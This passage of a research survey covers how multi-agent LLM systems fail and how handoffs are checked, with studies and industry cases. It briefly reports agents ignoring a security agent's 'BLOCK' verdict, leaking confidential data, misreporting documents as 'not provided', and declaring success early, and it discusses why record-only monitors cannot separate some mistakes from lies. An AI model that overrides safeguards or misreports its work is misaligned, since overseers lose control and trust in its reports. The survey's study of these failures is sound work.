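The researchers then had a model apply MAST labels to 100 runs of systems working outside their subject. Six failure modes related to roles and communication made up 59.1% of the total. An agent called "Legal Text Extractor" tried to calculate the efficiency of a heat engine. A "Validator" ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again.

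Many such runs still ended with the right answer, which the researchers call "illusory coordination". To measure it, they compared texts by similarity of meaning:

role alignment = *S*₁ × (1 − *S*₂)

*S*₁, or role alignment, is the similarity between an agent's output and its role description, and *S*₂ is the output's average similarity to the other agents' outputs. When the law system worked on science questions, its role alignment was only 22% of its value in law, yet it answered more questions correctly than the system trained on science. Low alignment is not always a fault, since an agent should ignore a legal role when the question is about physics. But a correct result doesn't show that the validator checked anything.

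In a further test, the agents' roles (what they were told to do) affected accuracy much more than their connections (which agents could read which others). Using roles from other subjects lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 18.6 percentage points, while using connections learned on other subjects changed it by between −5.4 and +2.8 points.

### Diagnosis by topology

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu and colleagues asked whether knowing a system's topology helps identify what went wrong. In 851 traces from the MAST collection, the kinds of failure differed strongly between topologies (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). Withholding and ignoring information were unusually common in layered pipelines, and all three verification failures were unusually common in star-shaped systems, where one central agent has to judge everything.

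The topology may not be the reason, because the systems also had different prompts, and Magentic-One had different tasks. All the layered traces came from ChatDev, all the star-shaped ones from Magentic-One and all those with a shared message pool from MetaGPT. The researchers therefore built all four of their topologies in one codebase and report similar patterns, but most of those runs contained planted faults.

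They also gave a judging model the topology, the usual failure rates for that topology and a short description of its weak points. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 modes. A perfect score is 1.

| Traces | Judge | Without topology | With topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST collection | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| MAST collection | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Traces with planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
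| Traces with planted faults | GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

Knowing the topology helped the weaker judge a lot on the MAST collection, where it amounts to knowing which system produced the trace, but only a little on the other traces. The low scores partly reflect errors in the labels, most of which came from o1. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on a model's reading of a single trace to decide what to repair.

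### Agents that serve different organisations

MAST covers teams with a shared goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers examined more than 2,500 runs with current models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and identified 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verification, and conduct.

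They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted each other's statements about what a document or database contained. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on another agent's quotations, without opening any of the four pages. A mistaken "no access" from one agent could also stop the whole group from trying again. When checks did happen, the software forced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and returning "FAIL".

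More reviewers wouldn't help if they all read the same messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two runs leave identical records but only one has kept to its goal, every monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and so is wrong about one of them. For example, a made-up reference in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by searching the literature.

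Some final reports described documents as "not provided" although another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. An outsider who reads only the messages can't tell such a mistake from a lie, which matters more when the agents' interests differ. To tell the difference, the researchers needed logs of what each agent could see.

Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but did nothing to resolve it. A merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while the warehouse record showed units available. The shopping agent noted the contradiction but still gave up the purchase. An escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until delivery, recorded conflicting tracking numbers but kept the money indefinitely instead of refunding it.

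Scores for the final result can hide these failures. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks of the outcome, although the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause. The study doesn't establish how common each failure is, because software did much of the tagging and may have missed cases. The same limitation applies to the finding that no agent checked a source.

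In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release engineer agent shipped the code anyway. The security agent had reviewed the package correctly, but its verdict was only a message, which the release engineer agent could ignore. The verdict would have blocked the release if the release tool had required the security agent's approval.

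## Message formats and rule-based checks at handoffs

One argument for fixed message formats is that software can enforce a verdict such as the security agent's "BLOCK" only if it can read what the agents hand over. MetaGPT required fixed documents, but its developers never tested the format separately from the roles and the workflow. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) came much closer to such a test.

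### A cipher task with a known shortest route

Each of 25 agents holds an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Each agent knows who holds the key to its own message but can write only to its direct neighbours. Agents therefore pass the encrypted text from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the key holder, who decrypts it and sends the result back the same way. All the agents do this at once, so each also forwards messages for others.

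An agent whose key is *d* steps away needs at least 2*d* messages. The researchers placed the keys as far away as possible. In a ring of 25 agents, every key is 12 steps away, so the minimum is 25 × 2 × 12, or 600 messages. The minimum is 624 in a chain, 96 in a star and 100 in a bipartite graph, where agents form two groups and write only to the other group.

In strict mode, agents fill in fixed fields for the message type, the encrypted text, its owner and the destination. The software rejects any message with a missing field. In free-text mode, agents can write messages in any format. The table shows the share of agents that recovered their message and, in brackets, the average number of messages sent.

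| Model | Chain, strict | Chain, free text | Ring, strict | Ring, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91% (1,248) | 96% (573) | 97% (729) | 100% (947) |
| Gemma4-31B | 85% (601) | 87% (835) | 89% (597) | 77% (1,078) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% (553) | 96% (646) | 75% (702) | 93% (720) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36% (549) | 37% (1,156) | 57% (624) | 47% (1,073) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% (874) | 5% (1,480) | 0% (471) | 0% (2,074) |

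Free text raised the average success rate for seven of the eleven models tested and lowered it for the other four. With only three runs per setting, many of the differences could be chance, but Qwen3.8-27B's gain on the chain is too large to be chance. On the star and the bipartite graph, where no key is more than two steps away, the five best models in strict mode all reached 99% or 100%. A message count below the minimum means that some messages never reached their destination.

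Each format prevents some failures and causes others. The fixed fields keep the owner and destination attached to a message at every step and let the software detect when an agent has copied a text wrongly. But in strict mode, 45% of GLM-5.2's messages on the chain were duplicates, compared with almost none in free text. With free text, agents tend to ask for confirmation, which roughly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's messages on the chain, from 581 to 1,139. The recipient also has to work out from prose what the sender wants.

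In strict mode on the chain, the small Qwen3.5-4B misrouted 40% of its messages, meaning it sent them away from their destination, while Gemma4-31B misrouted 0.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash none. The software can't count misrouted messages in free text because it can classify only messages with fields. Strict mode therefore makes failures easier to diagnose, even where it doesn't raise the success rate.

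Neither format helped the two gpt-oss models, which could not send several messages in one turn. They answered one request and dropped the rest.

The two modes also differ in their prompts. Under the free-text prompt, agents must decrypt a message and return the result in separate steps, while under the strict prompt they may do both in one turn. Some of the difference in results may come from such instructions.

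High success rates can also hide incomplete work. GLM-5.2 had a 96% success rate on the chain with free-text messages, which means that one of the 25 agents failed in every run and the group never finished the whole task.

### What a required format costs

A weak model may know the answer and still fail to write it in the required form. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, tested more than 20 multi-agent methods in one codebase. One of them, AgentVerse, first asks a model to list a set number of team members in a fixed format. If the software can't read the list, the run produces no answer. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 22% of AgentVerse's failures on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), 53% on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and 57% on MATH. (The figures for GPQA-Diamond add up to 102%, so its share may be slightly lower.)

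This drawback largely disappeared with a larger model from the same family. On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse did far worse than other methods with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, but with the 72-billion version it scored 72.0%, compared with 69.8% for a single plain call.

In the cipher task, the best of the newer models also handled the strict format perfectly on short routes. But on the ring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 69% of the time in strict mode and 99% in free text. Strong models seem able to follow a format, but following it over a long series of handoffs can still lower their success rate.

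Rule-based checks can also reject correct answers because of their format. Huang and colleagues scored AgentVerse on MATH with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. AgentVerse's accuracy was 79.0% when a model compared the meaning of each answer with the solution, but 25.6% under a common rule that compares the text. On a sample judged by people, the model-based scoring agreed with them more than 98% of the time and the best rule 65% of the time, so most of the answers that the text rule rejected were probably correct.

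### One handoff through Maat

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) describes a commercial system of the same name that checks handoffs with fixed rules and no language model. A designer first writes an "anchor", a record of what the workflow is allowed to do, such as price limits and approved customers. The software then compares each handoff with the anchor before the next agent receives it.

In Elina's example, an intake agent passes a request to a pricing agent, which passes a price to an invoicing agent. The contract allows a 10% discount, but the pricing agent grants 40%. Its arithmetic is correct, so without Maat the invoice goes out.

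Maat has seven general checks. Elina keeps the order in which they run secret, but in numerical order they would apply to the handoff from pricing to invoicing roughly like this:

1. Plan validation confirms that the workflow is complete and that pricing comes before invoicing.
2. Handoff validation looks for the required fields, such as the customer, the price and the discount.
3. Depth control sets how thorough the other checks should be.
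4. Role adherence tests whether the pricing agent has kept to pricing.
5. Health monitoring looks for signs that the agent has stopped working properly.
6. A circuit breaker takes an agent out of service if it keeps failing.
7. Entity consistency compares the customer and the product with those in earlier handoffs.

The handoff could pass all seven, because it is well formed and comes from a working agent. But a rule derived from the contract compares the discount with the limit and rejects the handoff because 40% exceeds 10%. Maat acts as a blocking gate in "intervene" mode, while in "warn" mode it would only record the problem and let the invoice go out.

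### False alarms in more than a third of halts

Elina tested Maat in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage, insurance claims and software development. Each had 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina inserted errors into the data and ran 174 trials each without Maat, in warn mode and in intervene mode. Maat halted 94 of the 174 intervene-mode trials, and Elina read the record of every halt.

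| Reason for the halt | Halts |
|---|---|
| An inserted error | 45 |
| A genuine error that nobody had inserted | 13 |
| An agent rightly unable to decide | 1 |
| False alarm | 35 |

False alarms therefore made up 37% of the halts and ended one run in five. All of them came from faults in the checks. In 22 cases, failures left over from earlier trials switched Maat to its strictest level, which requires a source for every value. The check looked for sources in only one part of the message and missed those the agents had supplied elsewhere. In eight cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no known allergies, as missing data. In four, it compared a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim with the payout for a valid claim. In the remaining case, it treated transaction counts as tax rates.

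Whether Maat does better than no check depends on how these false alarms are scored. The paper's first version reported gains in all six workflows, but the scoring in three of them had counted any early halt as a success. Elina withdrew the claim and published two corrected comparisons. In the first, which leaves out runs with unjustified halts, Maat improved the quality score by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and by 0.8% in software development. In the second, which counts those runs as failures, Maat did worse than no check in four of the six workflows, including 60.8% worse in hospital triage. The second comparison is closer to what a user would have experienced, since users can't remove false alarms in advance. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

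Elina does not report the share of errors that Maat caught or the delay it added. Some errors got through, including a changed patient number that the consistency check should have caught. When justified halts came early, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53% because the remaining agents never ran.

Even a correctly configured rule can't detect content that is well formed but wrong. If the pricing agent had chosen the wrong product and given a 10% discount on it, all the fields would still have been present and the discount would have been within its limit. People also make mistakes when they write rules. In one workflow with five customers, the anchor contained only one customer's contract. Such a mistake produces the same wrong verdict every time, which at least makes it easy to reproduce and correct.

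Rule-based checks work well for fixed limits, identities and totals. They added little in software development, where the agents reread the original specification and often corrected errors themselves.

### Moving state and stopping out of the model

Maat lets agents run the work and checks what they pass on. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, gave more of the control to ordinary code. Their system, EoG, looks for the causes of faults in computer systems, a task on which Sebin and colleagues found that agents often declared success too early. It works as follows:

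1. The code picks a service to examine, starting with those that raised alerts, and collects its logs, its measurements and any messages about its neighbours.
2. The model labels this one service as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or undecided. It can also suggest other services to examine.
3. If the label has changed, the code informs the neighbouring services and puts them back on the list.
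4. The code stops when the list is empty or the budget runs out. If a label keeps changing, the code sets it to "undecided".

For example, a database runs out of memory during a sale and looks like the origin of the fault. Traffic data then show that its extra load came from the service in front of it, and that this service's extra load also came from the one in front of it. The model relabels each service in turn until it reaches the website's front end, where the sale caused a surge in visitors. Without step 3, operators would restart the database, and its memory would fill up again.

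The researchers compared EoG with an agent that ran its own investigation and had more tools. Each system tried 35 incidents three times. The scores below are out of 100 and include only causes found in most of the runs.

| Model | Agent in control | Code in control (EoG) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

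The average gain is sevenfold, but it depends heavily on the two lowest scores in the first column. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, improved by about a quarter. The comparison also didn't control for compute. With GPT-5.1, EoG read more than twice as much text as the agent, though with Gemini it read less.

Jha and colleagues also tried describing the same procedure in the prompt and leaving the agent in control. Gemini found the cause in at least one of three runs for 71.4% of incidents, but never in more than one run for the same incident. GPT-5.1 scored 2.9%, compared with 88.6% when code ran the procedure. The models seem to have been unable to keep track of the list, the messages and the evidence all at once.

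EoG moves only part of the verification out of the model. The code checks whether each answer has the required format and queries the model once more if it doesn't. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of a label still depends on the model. Code can prevent skipped steps, lost notes and early stopping, but the model corrects a wrong judgement only if later evidence leads it to.

### Error rates of rules, tests and model reviewers

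Checks that require judgement need a different kind of evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. Training differs from a handoff, but checkers in both settings can accept wrong work or reject correct work.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, on 500 maths problems | 0% | 10.4% |
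| Model, on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised maths model, on other data | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting good work, for example when they treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different. Tests usually make the opposite mistake and accept bad work, since they cover only the cases their author thought of. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. A test's reliability also depends on who writes it. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected a correct solution.

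Model reviewers tend to accept too much, although the specialised model in the table rejected too much. The five-step chain in the first section succeeds 77.4% of the time without a gate. A gate with the rule's error rates would raise that to 96.3%, and one with the general model's error rates would raise it to 87.6%.

But the rule had an answer key, which a gate between agents rarely has. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of reviewers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer caught fell from 68% to 17%, probably because the remaining mistakes looked more convincing. The reviewer also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Results can be much better on short, clear tasks, such as the small programs in Farrag's study.

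### Does a reviewer from another family help?

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how well two sizes of a model judged solutions to 500 maths problems. The 70-billion-parameter version accepted all 385 correct solutions, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter version rejected 135 of 205 wrong solutions and 29 of 295 correct ones.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer a way to compare such reviewers. Suppose a model keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. In the long run, the share of correct results then equals the reviewer's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The benefit of the review is

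verifier gain = precision − accuracy without review

For the larger model this is 385/485 − 385/500, or 2.4 percentage points. For the smaller one it is 266/336 − 295/500, or 20.2 points. The larger model was much better at maths, but its review helped very little because it approved nearly everything. The formula assumes each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, which is often too optimistic.

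Lu and colleagues applied this measure to 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Among the strongest families, models gained least from reviewing their own answers, more from a reviewer in the same family, and most from one in another family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Reasoning training made models less useful for reviewing their own answers but more useful for reviewing those of other families. Self-review may have helped these models less because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5.

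Reviews helped more with maths and logic than with factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku without solving it, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

These results may overstate the benefit of using a reviewer from another model family. The reviewers in that comparison judged both strong and weak models, and weak models leave more mistakes to find. The study also covers single answers to test questions, not long agent runs. Still, Song's experiment with planted errors pointed in the same direction, so a designer who can use only one reviewer has good reason to choose one from a different family.

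Adding many more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes. In the usual formula for *n* equally correlated votes,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44.

### Voting among repeated runs

Instead of using a reviewer, a system can run the same step several times and take the most common answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr split a task into small actions and ran each one five times on a mixture of models. Their software groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it adds more runs, up to 13. A model then picks the best answer within the winning group.

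If each run is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that most of *n* runs are wrong is

*P* = Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2 and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs fail. With an error rate of 5% per run, five votes lower it to 0.12%, and 13 votes lower it to about one in a million. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, exactly the target that gives the system its name.

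Everything depends on independence. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 with more random sampling and 0.08 between model families. They also give an upper bound for correlated errors:

*P*(correlated) ≤ (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*

With ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the theory doesn't guarantee a rate close to 3.4 per million. The paper claims that the method tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the bound for 13 runs gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

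The paper's results also cast doubt on the assumption. About 11% of actions had no clear majority after five runs, but if each run had independently erred 5% of the time, two or more of the five would have been wrong for only 2.3% of actions. Some actions were probably much harder or more ambiguous than others, and voting helps those least. If each run is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong 32% of the time.

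Extra runs also can't correct a mistake that most of the first five share, because the software stops once there is a clear majority. Even if errors were independent, at least four of the first five runs would be wrong about 30 times per million. On yes-or-no questions, all wrong answers are the same, so these cases alone would exceed the reported rate.

Voting can still be useful. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, it beat both a single answer and a debate. Patel and colleagues ran their votes in parallel, so five runs took only about 47% longer than one. But agents can vote only on answers that software can compare, such as an invoice total. The vote also has to come before execution, because otherwise five runs could send five payments.

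After 13 runs, the software accepts the largest group even if it has no majority, so the vote as designed is not a blocking gate. A designer could instead send cases without a majority to a person. Agreement also does not protect against errors when all runs start from the same false information. If a customer's email wrongly promises a 40% discount, all five runs may grant it, but a rule that enforces the contract's discount limit would reject all five results.

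## Agent teams in practical use, 2025 and 2026

Several companies have described how they use agent teams on projects that last days or weeks, or in services for customers. Their accounts include problems that rarely appear in short benchmark tasks, such as hundreds of agents changing the same code at once. The accounts are less useful for judging whether a team was the right choice, because companies rarely repeat a large project with a different design and seldom write about projects they abandoned. Most also have a commercial interest in reporting success, so their reports of failures and redesigns are more credible than their reports of success.

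### Parallel search and conflicting code

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the agents behind Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The agents are arranged in a star topology. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents that look for information in parallel, while another subagent handles citations. Citations make a report easier to check, but adding them is a quality gate only if the system holds back claims that the cited source doesn't support.

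In Anthropic's internal evaluation, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. It probably also used many more tokens, which may explain some of the gain. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic estimated that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. The team may still be worth the extra money, because a single agent can't always make good use of that many tokens.

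Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, according to a company post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. The engineers dealt with such failures largely by changing the prompts. That is reasonable when an unnecessary subagent only wastes money, but a firm limit on the number of subagents would have to be built into the software that starts them.

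In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, presents context as the main determinant of an agent's reliability. The argument has three steps:

1. Every change to a program involves decisions that nobody writes down, such as how to handle an unusual input.
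2. An agent that receives only a short description of its subtask can't see the decisions that other agents have made.
3. Agents that write code in parallel therefore make conflicting decisions, and their parts may not fit together.

Yan's example, which also appears in jxnl's interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent builds the background and another builds the bird, each must guess the visual style and physics. Yan recommended giving agents the full record of earlier work instead of a single message, and argued that one agent with well-managed context often does better than a team.

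The argument is stronger for writing than for searching. When two search agents interpret a question differently, their notes overlap or leave gaps, and the lead agent can start another search. But two coding agents may produce a program that doesn't run if they interpret a design differently. Anthropic also considered its design a poor fit for most coding, so the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest.

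Yan's argument doesn't prove that parallel coding must fail. Agents can write down some shared decisions first, as MetaGPT's architect does when it specifies the interfaces between files. Tests can also expose conflicts afterwards. Two much larger coding projects in early 2026 relied on planning and tests.

### From a shared file to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on single projects for weeks. Wilson Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's engineers first avoided a fixed plan because they thought it would be too rigid. All agents had equal rank. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

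The file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three.

The engineers then let every agent read the file freely and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the project. The work went on for long periods without progress.

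The next design separated the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for specific areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others, then pushes its changes to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle begins with fresh agents. Plushcap's summary of *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later Cursor post, describes a version with thousands of agents under a root planner.

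The judge decides whether the project is complete, as Willison (2026) explains in a commentary on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. This is an improvement on CAMEL, where the AI user decided whether its own conversation was complete. However, the judge acts after workers have pushed their code, so it can't keep individual faulty changes out of the shared codebase.

Cursor had tried adding an "integrator" role to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but Lin reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved. A bottleneck is likely at this scale. If 200 workers each finish one change per hour and an integrator needs two minutes per change, the integrator can handle 30 changes per hour, and the queue grows by 170 changes every hour.

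Removing the integrator made sense for speed, and Lin notes that workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. But the integrator also handled quality control, and Lin gives no count of faults before and after the change, so the experience doesn't show that this control was unnecessary. Several integrators working in parallel, or an automatic test on every change, might have kept some of it without the queue.

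Some of the results had been checked more than others. The agents spent almost a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code, but Lin gives no test results for it. In another project, they spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from the web framework Solid to React. The new version passed the automatic tests, but Lin says it "still needs careful review". A third project made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that code into its product.

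It is hard to tell how much the new topology helped. The agents stopped avoiding difficult work after the change, which is good evidence that equal status had been a problem under those conditions. But the team also experimented with models and prompts, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the surrounding software. Agents of equal status might have done better than the first version if they had been given better prompts.

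### A C compiler with tests as the gate

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a team with even less central direction. He reports that 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

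The team had no orchestrator, and its agents sent each other no messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own Docker container. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared repository, changed the code, merged the other agents' changes and uploaded the result. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. The agents shared information only through the code, these claims and the notes they left in the repository.

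This resembles the shared file that failed at Cursor with twenty agents, but each task had its own lock, so agents didn't have to wait for access to a single file. Carlini's agents also had a large set of tests, and each failing test was a small task with a clear end. Lin describes nothing similar for Cursor's first design. The two teams used different models too, so no single explanation is certain.

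Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and other feedback, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. The test program printed only a few lines, since long output would fill an agent's context. It also had a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents could otherwise spend hours testing instead of making progress.

Late in the project, new features began to break parts of the compiler that already worked. Carlini added a continuous integration pipeline, which automatically tests every change, and enforced it more strictly so that new changes could not break existing code. The pipeline is a blocking gate on merging that doesn't require a manager to read the changes.

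A second failure came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel was one huge task instead of many small ones, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. More agents didn't help. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler:

1. A test program compiles a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
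2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If it fails, the program recompiles some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

Each agent could then work on bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these required a further search for pairs of files. GCC thus served as a reference for correct behaviour and as a way to divide the work. Few projects have a finished, trusted version of the same product to compare with.

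The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's with optimisations turned off, and it calls GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors. When Carlini tried to remove such limitations, new features and bug fixes again often broke existing functionality. Either the tests didn't cover that functionality, or the agents could no longer find changes that passed them.

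Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, gave the project an outside review. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he was generally impressed and argued that design matters more as AI automates the writing of code. Passing tests doesn't show that a design is good. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally checked.

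The tests also controlled only what entered the shared code. The agents could run commands in their containers without asking permission, and one agent accidentally ended the process that kept it running, which did no harm because it happened inside a container.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Computers can check mathematical proofs more completely than most software. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a small set of rules determines whether each step follows from earlier ones. If one step is wrong, the proof fails, no matter how many agents agreed on it or how convincing their explanation was.

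OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search by AI agents that ended with a formally verified proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smoothly moving fluid, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

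OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let them communicate within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. In all, work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message, so agents did a great deal of writing and reasoning between messages. A group of 10,000 has almost 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a message unless agents wrote to many readers at once.

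The agents could choose their own methods, but people directed the overall search. They told some groups to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. They also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, they used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with other groups, including the one that succeeded.

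The Lean check removed the need to review every message for errors. A false idea could waste computation, but it couldn't become part of an accepted proof. Both this project and the compiler suggest that a strong final check lets agents work without a fixed sequence of steps. However, such a check doesn't organise the work and gives little help in finding good results. Carlini had to find a way to divide up the kernel, and OpenAI's staff had to move agents and share ideas between groups.

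This arrangement also requires a budget for many failed attempts. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the tokens for all the problems the agents tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. By the same method, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. The actual cost of running the unreleased model isn't public.

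Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that writing proofs for a computer to check was extremely tedious until very recently. If verification takes 17 hours of an AI model's time instead of months of an expert's, a team can use it routinely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

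Even a complete check in Lean verifies only that the stated theorem follows. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they care about. Lean also can't settle a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

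### A reviewer that hasn't seen the conversation

Most software has some tests but nothing as complete as a proof checker, and Cognition's later designs show one response to this. On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that Yan's view had changed and that Devin now used a few specific multi-agent designs. According to Cognition, in the designs that work, extra agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can investigate or criticise but only one changes the code.

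In one design, Devin writes a change and a separate agent reviews it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Cognition's account, reports that the reviewer sees only the change and rediscovers whatever else it needs by reading the code. This seems to contradict Yan's advice to share as much context as possible.

But the two jobs need different information. The writer has to know earlier decisions to stay consistent with them. A reviewer that knows the same history may accept a mistaken assumption without examining it. Leaving out the history also shortens the reviewer's context, which may help because models tend to make worse decisions when given a very long text. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, since a critic with no memory of doing the work was more useful than self-checking.

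Cognition reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and that 58% of these are severe problems such as logic errors and security holes. This suggests that the review is useful, but the figures don't show what share of bugs it catches or how many false alarms it raises. The two agents often go through several rounds and find new bugs each time, so a single review must miss some bugs or the repairs must introduce new ones.

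The reviewer lacks context and may object to something the user asked for, so the writing agent filters the reviewer's findings using the original instructions. This prevents endless arguments and unrequested work, but it also lets the writing agent overrule the review of its own code. For example, if a user asks for a login page that stores passwords in plain text, the reviewer may report a security hole, and the writing agent may dismiss the warning because the user asked for plain-text storage. A designer who needs a blocking gate would have to send severe findings to a person instead.

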